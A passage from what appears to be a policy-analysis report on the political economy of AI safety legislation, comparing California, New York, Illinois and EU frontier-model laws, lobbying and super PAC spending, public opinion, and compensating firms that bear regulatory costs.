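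The discount should probably be larger for a company's own cost forecast. Harrington and colleagues left industry estimates out of their comparison because firms may overstate costs for strategic reasons. They describe a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts of capital spending on pollution control with actual spending. Forecasts by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranged from 26% below actual spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Neither study provides a standard percentage to subtract from a company's forecast.

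Agencies' estimates are a poor guide to what waiting would cost a firm, because they cover equipment and running costs but usually leave out disrupted production, managers' time and slower innovation. Auditors may learn to work more cheaply, as pollution engineers did, but that would not shorten a three-month hold.

The discounted figure is the right one for judging whether a rule is worth having, but predicting resistance requires knowing what the company's managers privately believe the rule would cost them. If they expect to lose $1.6 billion, they will fight accordingly, even if the true figure turns out to be $400 million. Their statements to investors, who can sue if misled, are better evidence of that belief than their statements to a committee.

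### Why exempt firms may resist too

A rule may also meet resistance from firms it does not cover. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit most voters if some of them cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain or lose. This can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody minds risk.

Suppose a reform affects 100 people, of whom 51 will gain $5 each and 49 will lose $1 each, and 49 of the winners know that they will win. The other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of them therefore expects to lose about $0.76 on average ((2 × $5 − 49 × $1) ÷ 51 ≈ −$0.76) and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although it would have made the group $206 better off, and 51 people would have supported it once they had seen the results.

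Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them turn out to dislike. They can then repeal it, but if they reject a good reform, they never find out who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this creates a bias towards the status quo. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business leaders opposed freer trade but became its strongest defenders once it was in place. However, authoritarian governments imposed those reforms, so the cases offer little help to anyone who has to win a vote.

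Something similar may happen with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Imagine 1,000 start-ups below the threshold, each of which would gain $100,000 because the rule slows down larger rivals. Twenty will eventually grow past the threshold and pay $20 million each. If the start-ups knew which twenty, the other 980 would favour the rule. Because they don't know, each faces a 2% chance of paying $20 million, an expected cost of $400,000. Each therefore expects to be $300,000 worse off, so all 1,000 have reason to object.

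A start-up with $300,000 at stake will not pay for a $10 million campaign, though it may well sign a letter. Its investors have more reason to pay. A venture capital fund owns shares in many start-ups and makes most of its money from the few that become very large, which are also the ones most likely to cross the threshold. The fund may therefore have a concentrated stake in a rule even if the rule exempts nearly every company it has invested in.

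Start-ups that are exempt from a rule may have their own reasons to oppose it, and are not necessarily speaking for larger competitors. They may worry that the legislature will lower the threshold later, or that the developer whose model they build on will pass its costs on to them. If a start-up still objects after the sponsor has offered a firm guarantee that the rule will never cover it, uncertainty about coverage was probably not its main concern.

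### Counting the veto points

The next step is to list each point at which the bill could be blocked, who controls it, and which of the payers that person is likely to listen to. For a US federal bill, one such point is the Senate filibuster. Ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports. After the November 2026 elections, a spokesman for Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation of AI, told supporters of regulation that nothing could pass without 60 votes in the Senate, according to NDTV Profit.

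Multiplying the chances together, as in the earlier example where seven decision points at 80% each gave about 21%, treats the decisions as independent, but real decisions are linked. If one factor, such as the president's opinion, settled all seven, a bill that survived the first would survive the rest, and its overall chance would be 80%. The true chance is somewhere between the two figures, so simple multiplication tends to give an estimate that is too low.

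In the earlier example, an opponent halved the bill's overall chance of passing by winning over one committee chairman. Supporters gain much less from a single success. If they raise the chance of approval at one decision point from 80% to 100%, the bill's overall chance rises only from 21% to 26%.

The odds at each point should be based on earlier bills of similar strictness. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 US state legislators and followed four debates over AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, they found considerable cooperation between the parties, partly because neither had yet settled on a position. Cooperation shrank as lobbying became more coordinated and legislators took up stronger measures. Anyone who estimated the audit bill's chances from a unanimous vote to set up an AI task force would be far too optimistic.

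### What lobbying did to a climate bill

The best available estimate of how corporate lobbying spending affects a costly bill comes from climate policy. The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

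Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how much difference that lobbying made. They first had to work out which firms would lose. As emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains, people could bet on the bill's passage in a prediction market at the time. If a firm's shares fell when the market odds of passage rose, investors expected the bill to hurt that firm. This method measures a firm's loss without relying on its claims, but it works only for companies with traded shares.

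Meng and Rode combined these estimates with lobbying records and found that expected losers lobbied more effectively than expected winners. On balance, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives this as a fall from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode put the expected social cost at $60 billion in 2018 dollars. This implies that they valued the bill at about $460 billion ($60 billion divided by 0.13), so the expected cost would be proportionally lower if the bill was worth less.

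The 13-point estimate is less certain than it sounds. Nobody can observe the same bill without the lobbying, so Meng and Rode inferred the effect from a game-theoretic model of how firms on each side respond to one another. But even half the effect would have been a bargain for a firm with a great deal to lose. A company facing a $1.6 billion loss would break even if it spent $16 million for each percentage point cut from the bill's chance of passing.

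emLab reports that the study also found diminishing returns to lobbying for both winners and losers. If that holds for AI, a side with ten times the money has less than ten times the influence, and the first few million dollars a poorer side raises will gain it more influence than its opponents get from their last few million.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

In 2026 both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on congressional elections through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Leading the Future was funded by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

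NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The win rates are 85% and 59%, so Leading the Future seems to have gotten much more for its money.

But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, and Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates with a 98% chance each and eight with a 50% chance each can expect about 43 wins out of 48, even if its money makes no difference. A group that backs 17 candidates in close races and raises each one's chance from 50% to 60% can expect only about 10 wins, but almost two of those are seats its side would otherwise have lost. The real groups' records are much like these hypothetical ones, so Leading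 the Future may have had no effect on who won.

National politics also affected the results. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Because it was a bad year for the party, these losses are weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, so Bores's defeat did not give the seat to an opponent of regulation.

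Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about deterring other legislators from sponsoring AI laws. If so, the measure of its success would be the number of bills that legislators decided not to introduce, which nobody can count. The campaign also hurt the group. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

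Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. But a group that wants to block a bill needs only a few friendly legislators in key positions, and money spent on safe seats may buy access to people who will stay in Congress for decades.

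Published totals for this spending differ a good deal. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records up to late October, while Stan cites a tracker called Tech Influence Watch.

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First, by its own count | Over $63 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
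| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker found. Part of the gap must come from races outside Congress, such as the one in Florida. Public First's own total may also include staff, general advertising or other costs that a tracker would not assign to a particular seat. Sledge's figure is the lowest because it leaves out the general election. He counts $21.3 million for the Bores race, slightly less than the $23 million that the two groups' rounded figures imply. By any of these counts, a large share of the money went to that one primary.

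The amount the losers could spend is a better guide to future resistance than the amount they have spent so far. A three-month hold would cost the developer in the example about 30 times Leading the Future's $54 million. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million on the same elections, and Elon Musk spent over $445 million. AI companies facing a serious prospect of binding limits could afford to spend far more than they did in 2026.

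### When public opinion outweighs money

Polls consistently find that the public wants AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers measure how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal.

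The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was about four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries, and was not statistically significant in China. It did not differ between people on the left and the right.

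The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not catastrophes or halting the training of a model. The proposals also did not include a price, and a voter who prefers safety in the abstract might feel differently about losing a service or paying more for it. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that well-educated, well-paid professionals put less weight on safety than other people. If legislators spend much of their time with such professionals, they may underestimate how popular safety rules are.

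American polls agree in finding support for making AI companies liable for harm. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report a survey for the Institute for Family Studies of almost 6,200 people, mostly in six states with important elections or AI laws. About 80% nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 69% would hold a company liable if its system went rogue and shut down a power plant. In a randomised test, voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured liability for harm to children, but Toscano and Stone warn against taking such statements about future votes too literally. The institute has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws, though that would not explain why other polls also find support for liability.

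In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. On the same day, about 40 local votes went against new data centres. Much of this hostility concerns electricity, jobs and the power of technology companies, and someone who votes against a nearby data centre may have no opinion about auditing a model before its release.

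The polls therefore show which side people would take if they were paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on issues voters ignore, because politicians and journalists rely on managers' expertise and nobody loses an election over the result. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have to consider the voters, and managers' expertise and lobbying have less influence.

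AI has become a more prominent issue since 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of local officials who wanted AI regulated rose from 56% in spring 2022 to 74% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The surveys cannot prove that publicity caused the change, but the timing fits Culpepper's account. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws also fits, because the vote was conspicuous and the question was simple.

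Public attention also varies over the life of a single bill. Suppose the audit bill faces seven veto points. The public is watching at three of them, the two floor votes and the president's signature, and the bill has a 90% chance of surviving each. The other four are committee decisions that few people follow, and the companies have lowered the bill's chance at each to 60%. Its overall chance is about 9%. If supporters draw enough attention to two of the committees to raise the odds at each to 90%, the overall chance rises to 21%.

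It is hard to draw attention to technical details. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of how the EPA wrote its limits on industrial water pollution between 1972 and 1978. Industry submitted most of the comments, and nearly all of those on costs and on the exact reductions required. Environmental groups commented rarely, and mostly about how quickly the agency was working. The agency loosened the limits between the first draft and the final rule.

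## Choosing what the rule requires and whom it covers

Companies resist a rule more strongly when they expect to lose more from it, and a drafter can change that loss by requiring something cheaper or by covering different companies. California, New York and Illinois all tried this with frontier developers between 2024 and 2026. Their legislators copied much of one another's wording, so the bills are unusually easy to compare.

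### What each kind of duty costs a company

Disclosure rules usually cost firms the least. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), states that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. It also lets developers use an existing model card, their own summary of a model's uses and test results, instead of a new report. In the earlier example, a framework cost $3 million, far too little to justify a $10 million campaign. Companies still complained to legislators about needless paperwork and exposed trade secrets, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

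SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can seek a fine if they do not. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a developer that commits to withholding any model that fails a particular test takes on a legal duty that a rival with a vaguer framework avoids.

Incident reporting is cheap in a normal year, since a company needs little more than a procedure and somebody on call. The argument is over what counts as an incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 required companies to report the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The San Francisco Public Press reports that on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted, legislators narrowed the requirement to thefts that cause death or injury. If a foreign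 spy agency steals a company's weights, the company may now not have to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury.

With an audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what it claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a developer manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements but cannot hold back a model. Suppose such an audit costs $5 million a year in fees and staff time. Over ten years that is $50 million, half the loss at which a $10 million campaign would pay for itself. The five companies in the earlier audit bill each faced a cost of $300 million, nearly all of it from having to stop training until the auditors approved.

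Audits are more likely to cause conflict over access than over fees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time. But audits are popular with the public. The paper also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if these slowed development, so respondents had at least some idea of the trade-off.

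The cost of liability depends on events that nobody can forecast well. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If a violation harmed someone or created an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million.

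The damages had no ceiling. If a developer privately put the chance of a $10 billion award at 1 in 1,000 a year, it would expect to lose $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years, just enough to make the campaign worthwhile. At 1 in 100, it would expect to lose $1 billion over the same ten years. A developer that is confident in its models should mind liability less than one that has doubts, although even a confident developer may fear that a court will blame it for something a customer did. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with its rivals', but made none of them conclusive. Supporters can argue that this approach leaves each company free to find the cheapest precautions, but a company's lawyers are more likely to notice that they cannot tell in advance which precautions would be enough.

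A company that needs a licence must get permission before it acts. New York's final law requires registration rather than a licence. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the law does not say that the regulator may refuse a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A regulator that could refuse permission, or was slow to grant it, could cause the three-month delay that cost the developer in the earlier example $1.6 billion.

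The heaviest duty lets the state stop a model. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to be able to shut their models down quickly, and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* says the ban covers models that the developer itself determines to be too dangerous, but the bill's text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) does not leave that decision to the developer. A company could therefore release a model in good faith and later face an attorney general who judged the risk differently.

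This order holds only for typical versions of each duty. A licence that takes a week to get burdens a firm less than an audit that takes a year, and a ban with a trivial penalty may burden it less than either.

### Seven texts compared

New York's RAISE Act appears twice in the table, because the governor and the legislature rewrote it after it had passed.

| Text | Main duties | Coverage | Maximum penalty | Votes and outcome | Changes of position |
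|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocol; shutdown capability; no release at unreasonable risk; annual audit; incident reports in 72 hours | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; costly fine-tuned versions; operators of large computing clusters | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9; governor vetoed it | Anthropic gave it hesitant backing after amendments |
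| California SB 53 (2025) | Published framework that the developer must follow; model reports; incident reports in 15 days | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | Assembly 57–7, Senate 29–8; governor signed it | Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047; Anthropic, now in open support |
| New York RAISE Act as passed (2025) | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports in 72 hours | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; some smaller models derived from them | $10 million, then $30 million | Senate nearly unanimous; governor signed it after agreeing changes | Governor Hochul wanted narrower terms |
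| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Much as SB 53, but incident reports in 72 hours; registration and fees | As SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Governor signed it in March 2026; in force January 2027 | Legislature accepted California's approach |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much as SB 53, plus an annual independent audit from 2028; registration and fees | Much as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Senate 52–5, House 110–0; law since July 2026 | OpenAI endorsed the three-state approach |
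| California SB 813 (2026) | State designates independent evaluators; developers need not use them | Evaluators that apply | None for declining an evaluation | Enacted September 2026 | — |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | Auditors must register by 2029 | AI auditors | None for developers | Enacted as a companion to SB 813 | — |

The first version of New York's bill was almost as severe as SB 1047. For a model that cost $100 million to train, both set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, though SB 1047's maximums rose with the cost of the model. New York's bill also penalized any breach, while SB 1047 required that the breach cause or threaten harm.

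The final version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, cut the penalties by 90% and removed the ban on release. It also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so a theft of weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. In autumn 2025 the San Francisco Public Press had reported that New York stood up to the industry better than California on fines, trade secrets and stolen weights, but the amendments removed nearly all of that difference.

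In return, New York's legislators got a final law that creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers pay for the office, which can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. California's law has no such office. If the New York office uses its powers, its regulations could gradually give developers there more duties than those in California.

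Critics of SB 53 have concentrated on its fine, whose maximum legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million. The law fines a developer for failing to publish or report something, for making false statements or for breaking its own framework. It sets no fine for a disaster as such, and it leaves victims free to sue under other laws. The San Francisco Public Press therefore misreads the law when it divides $1 million by the 50 casualties that define a catastrophe and arrives at $20,000 per life. Even so, the maximum fine is small for a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

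California's two laws of 2026 put no duty on developers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that under SB 813 an organisation can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire it. If a later law made evaluation compulsory, there would already be approved evaluators, so opponents could no longer object that nobody is qualified to do the work.

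An auditor's independence will be harder to secure than its qualifications. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in voluntary arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

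### Whom to cover

The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047, though very few companies could then afford to train a model that cost over $100 million. The bill would have directly regulated some of the others too. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut them off. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (adjusting with additional data) a covered model.

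Others may have worried about future changes to SB 1047's compute threshold, which a state agency would have revised every year from 2027. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument may explain why this would alarm a start-up that expected never to train a covered model but could not be certain. But the agency could change only the amount of computation. The bill itself set the $100 million minimum, so a small company's exemption was safer than it may have seemed. SB 53 is clearer, since the state's technology department may only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to pass.

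SB 53 also protects smaller companies with a revenue test, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million in late August 2025, according to Transformer. Only five companies met both tests at the time, according to the San Francisco Public Press: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The change weakened an argument that had hurt SB 1047, which investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had opposed in the name of "Little Tech". Founders of small companies make more sympathetic witnesses against a bill than managers of large ones such as Google.

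Narrow coverage can also strengthen opposition, because, as Olson's argument implies, the fewer companies share a cost, the more reason each has to fight it. But wide coverage adds many small opponents. A few hundred small companies have employees in far more legislators' districts than five large ones do, and a trade association can collect a small fee from each of them. For a cheap duty, such as publishing a framework, narrow coverage is clearly easier to pass, because it removes the small opponents without giving the large ones a reason to spend money fighting it. For an expensive duty, narrow coverage still removes the small opponents, but the large ones have a reason to fight.

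Thresholds based on compute, training cost and revenue also cover different companies. A start-up might raise $2 billion, spend $300 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and have revenue of $20 million. The RAISE Act as passed would have applied to it in full. Under SB 53 it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but not publish a framework, even if its model were as capable as Google's. A revenue test is easy to check and spares companies that have little money for lawyers, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do.

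Compute is a better guide, but it gets worse with time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would need only 3 × 10^25 in two years, and a new developer could build an equally capable model without coming under the law. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The original RAISE Act addressed part of this problem by covering distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, if they cost more than $5 million. The amended version dropped that clause.

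Kalkar and colleagues object to basing a rule's coverage on models at all. They argue that the need for an independent check depends on how someone uses a model, since the same model may screen job applicants or draft emails. Their objection is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones, because a criminal who steals a model or tricks it into helping build a weapon will not be using it in the setting that an evaluator approved.

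### Europe's two tiers

The European Union also settled on heavier duties for fewer models in its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed such rules and proposed that the models' makers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The French and German governments each hoped that a young company in their own country, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, would compete with the Americans.

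The compromise of December 2023 created two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes a systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though very few models had reached that level at the time. The tiers kept the heaviest duties away from most developers, though the three governments did not get the self-regulation they had wanted.

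The European Union's penalties are far larger than any American state's. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $65 billion in revenue, that is about $1.95 billion, nearly two thousand times SB 53's maximum.

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The signatures are weak evidence that the companies welcomed the rules, because the duties bind them whether or not they sign, and a company that refuses only has to prove its compliance in some other way. According to Transformer, the code requires signatories to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full,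 so it requires less public disclosure than SB 53 does.

### Whether lighter rules pass

The votes on California's two bills complicate their apparent lesson that a lighter rule passes where a stricter one fails. SB 1047, the stricter bill, passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, before the governor vetoed it. SB 53 did better in the Assembly, winning 89% of the votes cast compared with 75% for SB 1047, but the two were almost level in the Senate, at 78% and 77%.

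Much the same happened in New York. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the state Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously, with its ban on release and $30 million penalties intact. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated away most of the bill's severity. In both states, the governor insisted on lighter rules.

There are several plausible reasons. A company can focus on one governor more easily than on a majority of legislators. Governors also answer for the whole state's economy and often want to run for higher office. Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, needed money from the technology industry. Some legislators may also vote more freely for a popular bill if they expect the governor to soften or veto it. If so, a lopsided vote for a strict bill is weak evidence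 of how they would vote if their decision were final.

New York is the cleaner comparison because the same governor dealt with a strict and a light version of the same bill within a few months. Hochul said the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul may have wanted to reduce the burden on developers or to match the rules of the state where most of them are based. It is unknown whether she would have vetoed the original bill.

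Illinois then passed SB 315, a more demanding law than California or New York had enacted. It requires audits, which neither state's law does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had removed an audit clause from SB 53 in August 2025, even though it would not have taken effect until 2030. Nine months later, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for audits that begin in 2028.

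SB 315 had advantages that don't appear in its text. Developers already had to obey California's law, so the audit was most of what the Illinois bill added. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had endorsed the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard. The bill also moved fast once the amendments began. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that it sat idle for about a year as a "Business-Tech" bill until its Senate sponsor filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. Both houses had passed it by 29 May, which left opponents 18 days.

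A light rule can also fail. Utah's HB 286 required mainly disclosure from frontier developers, and it died in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. The Trump administration opposes separate state rules for AI, so the sponsor could not have resolved its objection by weakening the bill or reducing its cost. Utah's Republican legislature also had more reason than California's to listen to a Republican president.

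In Connecticut, industry groups asked the governor to veto SB 5, but he signed it. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite the act under a different number, describe an omnibus law with a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five independent organisations to assess AI systems. Because the law covers many subjects, it is not closely comparable to SB 53 or HB 286, and a governor may sign an omnibus law for parts unrelated to frontier developers. His signature still shows that an industry's request for a veto does not always succeed, even at the stage where California's and New York's strictest bills met difficulty.

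The Utah and Connecticut cases suggest that sponsors should ask who can stop a bill and what that person objects to. Lowering the bill's cost helps with a governor who worries about jobs and donors, but not with a president who wants no state law at all. Sponsors who weaken a bill in advance for such an opponent give up its substance without reducing the opposition.

### What else changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

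California's two attempts differed in their origins as well as their strictness. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from experts including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Transformer found that their recommendations, published in June 2025, mostly resembled the policies Newsom had vetoed but contained no serious discussion of legal liability. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the report. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom could claim to be following his own experts by signing it, while a second veto would have meant rejecting their advice.

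The report did not protect every clause, however. It had recommended third-party checks on developers, and legislators still deleted the audits.

Federal politics had changed as well. The Trump administration had replaced Biden's and wanted fewer rules for AI, Congress had passed no safety law, and the Senate had just refused to block state AI laws. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom justified the law partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". That argument would have been weaker in 2024, when Washington seemed more likely to act. The argument also suited a Democratic governor whom many expected to run for president in 2028. He was careful not to sound hostile to the industry. The headline of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial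 intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as good for the industry.

The companies' positions had also changed, though not all in the same way. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower version of this request, letting a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least as strict. Meanwhile, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president were putting money into new super PACs, so by some measures the opposition was better funded than in 2024. Even so, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance of SB 53 becoming law at roughly 75%.

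With only two bills and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The amendments might have helped separate the effects, but the negotiations were private. The Assembly's appropriations committee decides behind closed doors which of several hundred bills may proceed, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement there. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had requested each change, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

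The later state laws hint at why SB 1047 failed. Illinois restored the audit within nine months, but none of the three states has restored the ban on releasing a dangerous model or SB 1047's penalties tied to the cost of training. Those clauses could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, while an audit that delays nothing might cost $5 million a year. If Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because of cost, he probably vetoed it over liability and the ban on release, and Wiener might have kept the audits in SB 53 had he tried a year later.

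## Deciding whether and how to compensate those who pay

SB 53 became law without the clauses that would have cost developers the most. A sponsor who wants to keep an expensive clause can instead compensate the companies that would pay for it. Compensation can be anything they value, such as cash, free permits, an exemption, extra time or legal protection.

### Why winners seldom pay losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each argued that a policy is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off. The audit bill in the earlier example passes this test, since each household could pay about $11.50 to cover the companies' losses and keep $18.50 of its $30 benefit. But the test doesn't require the winners to actually pay, and a company that expects no compensation will fight the bill however large the surplus is.

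A bill's sponsor can deter companies from campaigning against it without compensating them for their whole loss. In the example, a $10 million campaign is worthwhile for a company only if the bill would cost it more than $100 million. If the bill paid each company $200 million, each one's net loss would fall from $300 million to $100 million. The payments would total $1 billion, or about $7.70 a household. The companies would still dislike the bill, but they would no longer gain by spending $10 million to stop it.

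Winners rarely make such an offer, partly because they are still scattered. No household will volunteer its $7.70, so the legislature has to raise the money through taxes. That makes the bill's cost visible and usually sends it to another committee that can block it.

Losers may also doubt that they will be compensated. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that powerful groups block new technology mainly when it threatens their political power. A group that expects to stay powerful can allow the change and take a share of the gains later, for instance through taxes, but one that expects to lose power has to rely on a promise of payment that the winners have little reason to keep once the group can no longer hurt them. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this helped explain why the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary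 held back industry, while those of Britain and Germany, whose political position was safer, did not.

If a company thinks there is an even chance that a later Congress will cancel the payment, a promise of $200 million is worth only $100 million to it. The sponsor would have to promise $400 million to make the offer worth $200 million, and that is more than the bill costs the company. Paying in advance removes the doubt, but then the company can take the money and fight the bill anyway.

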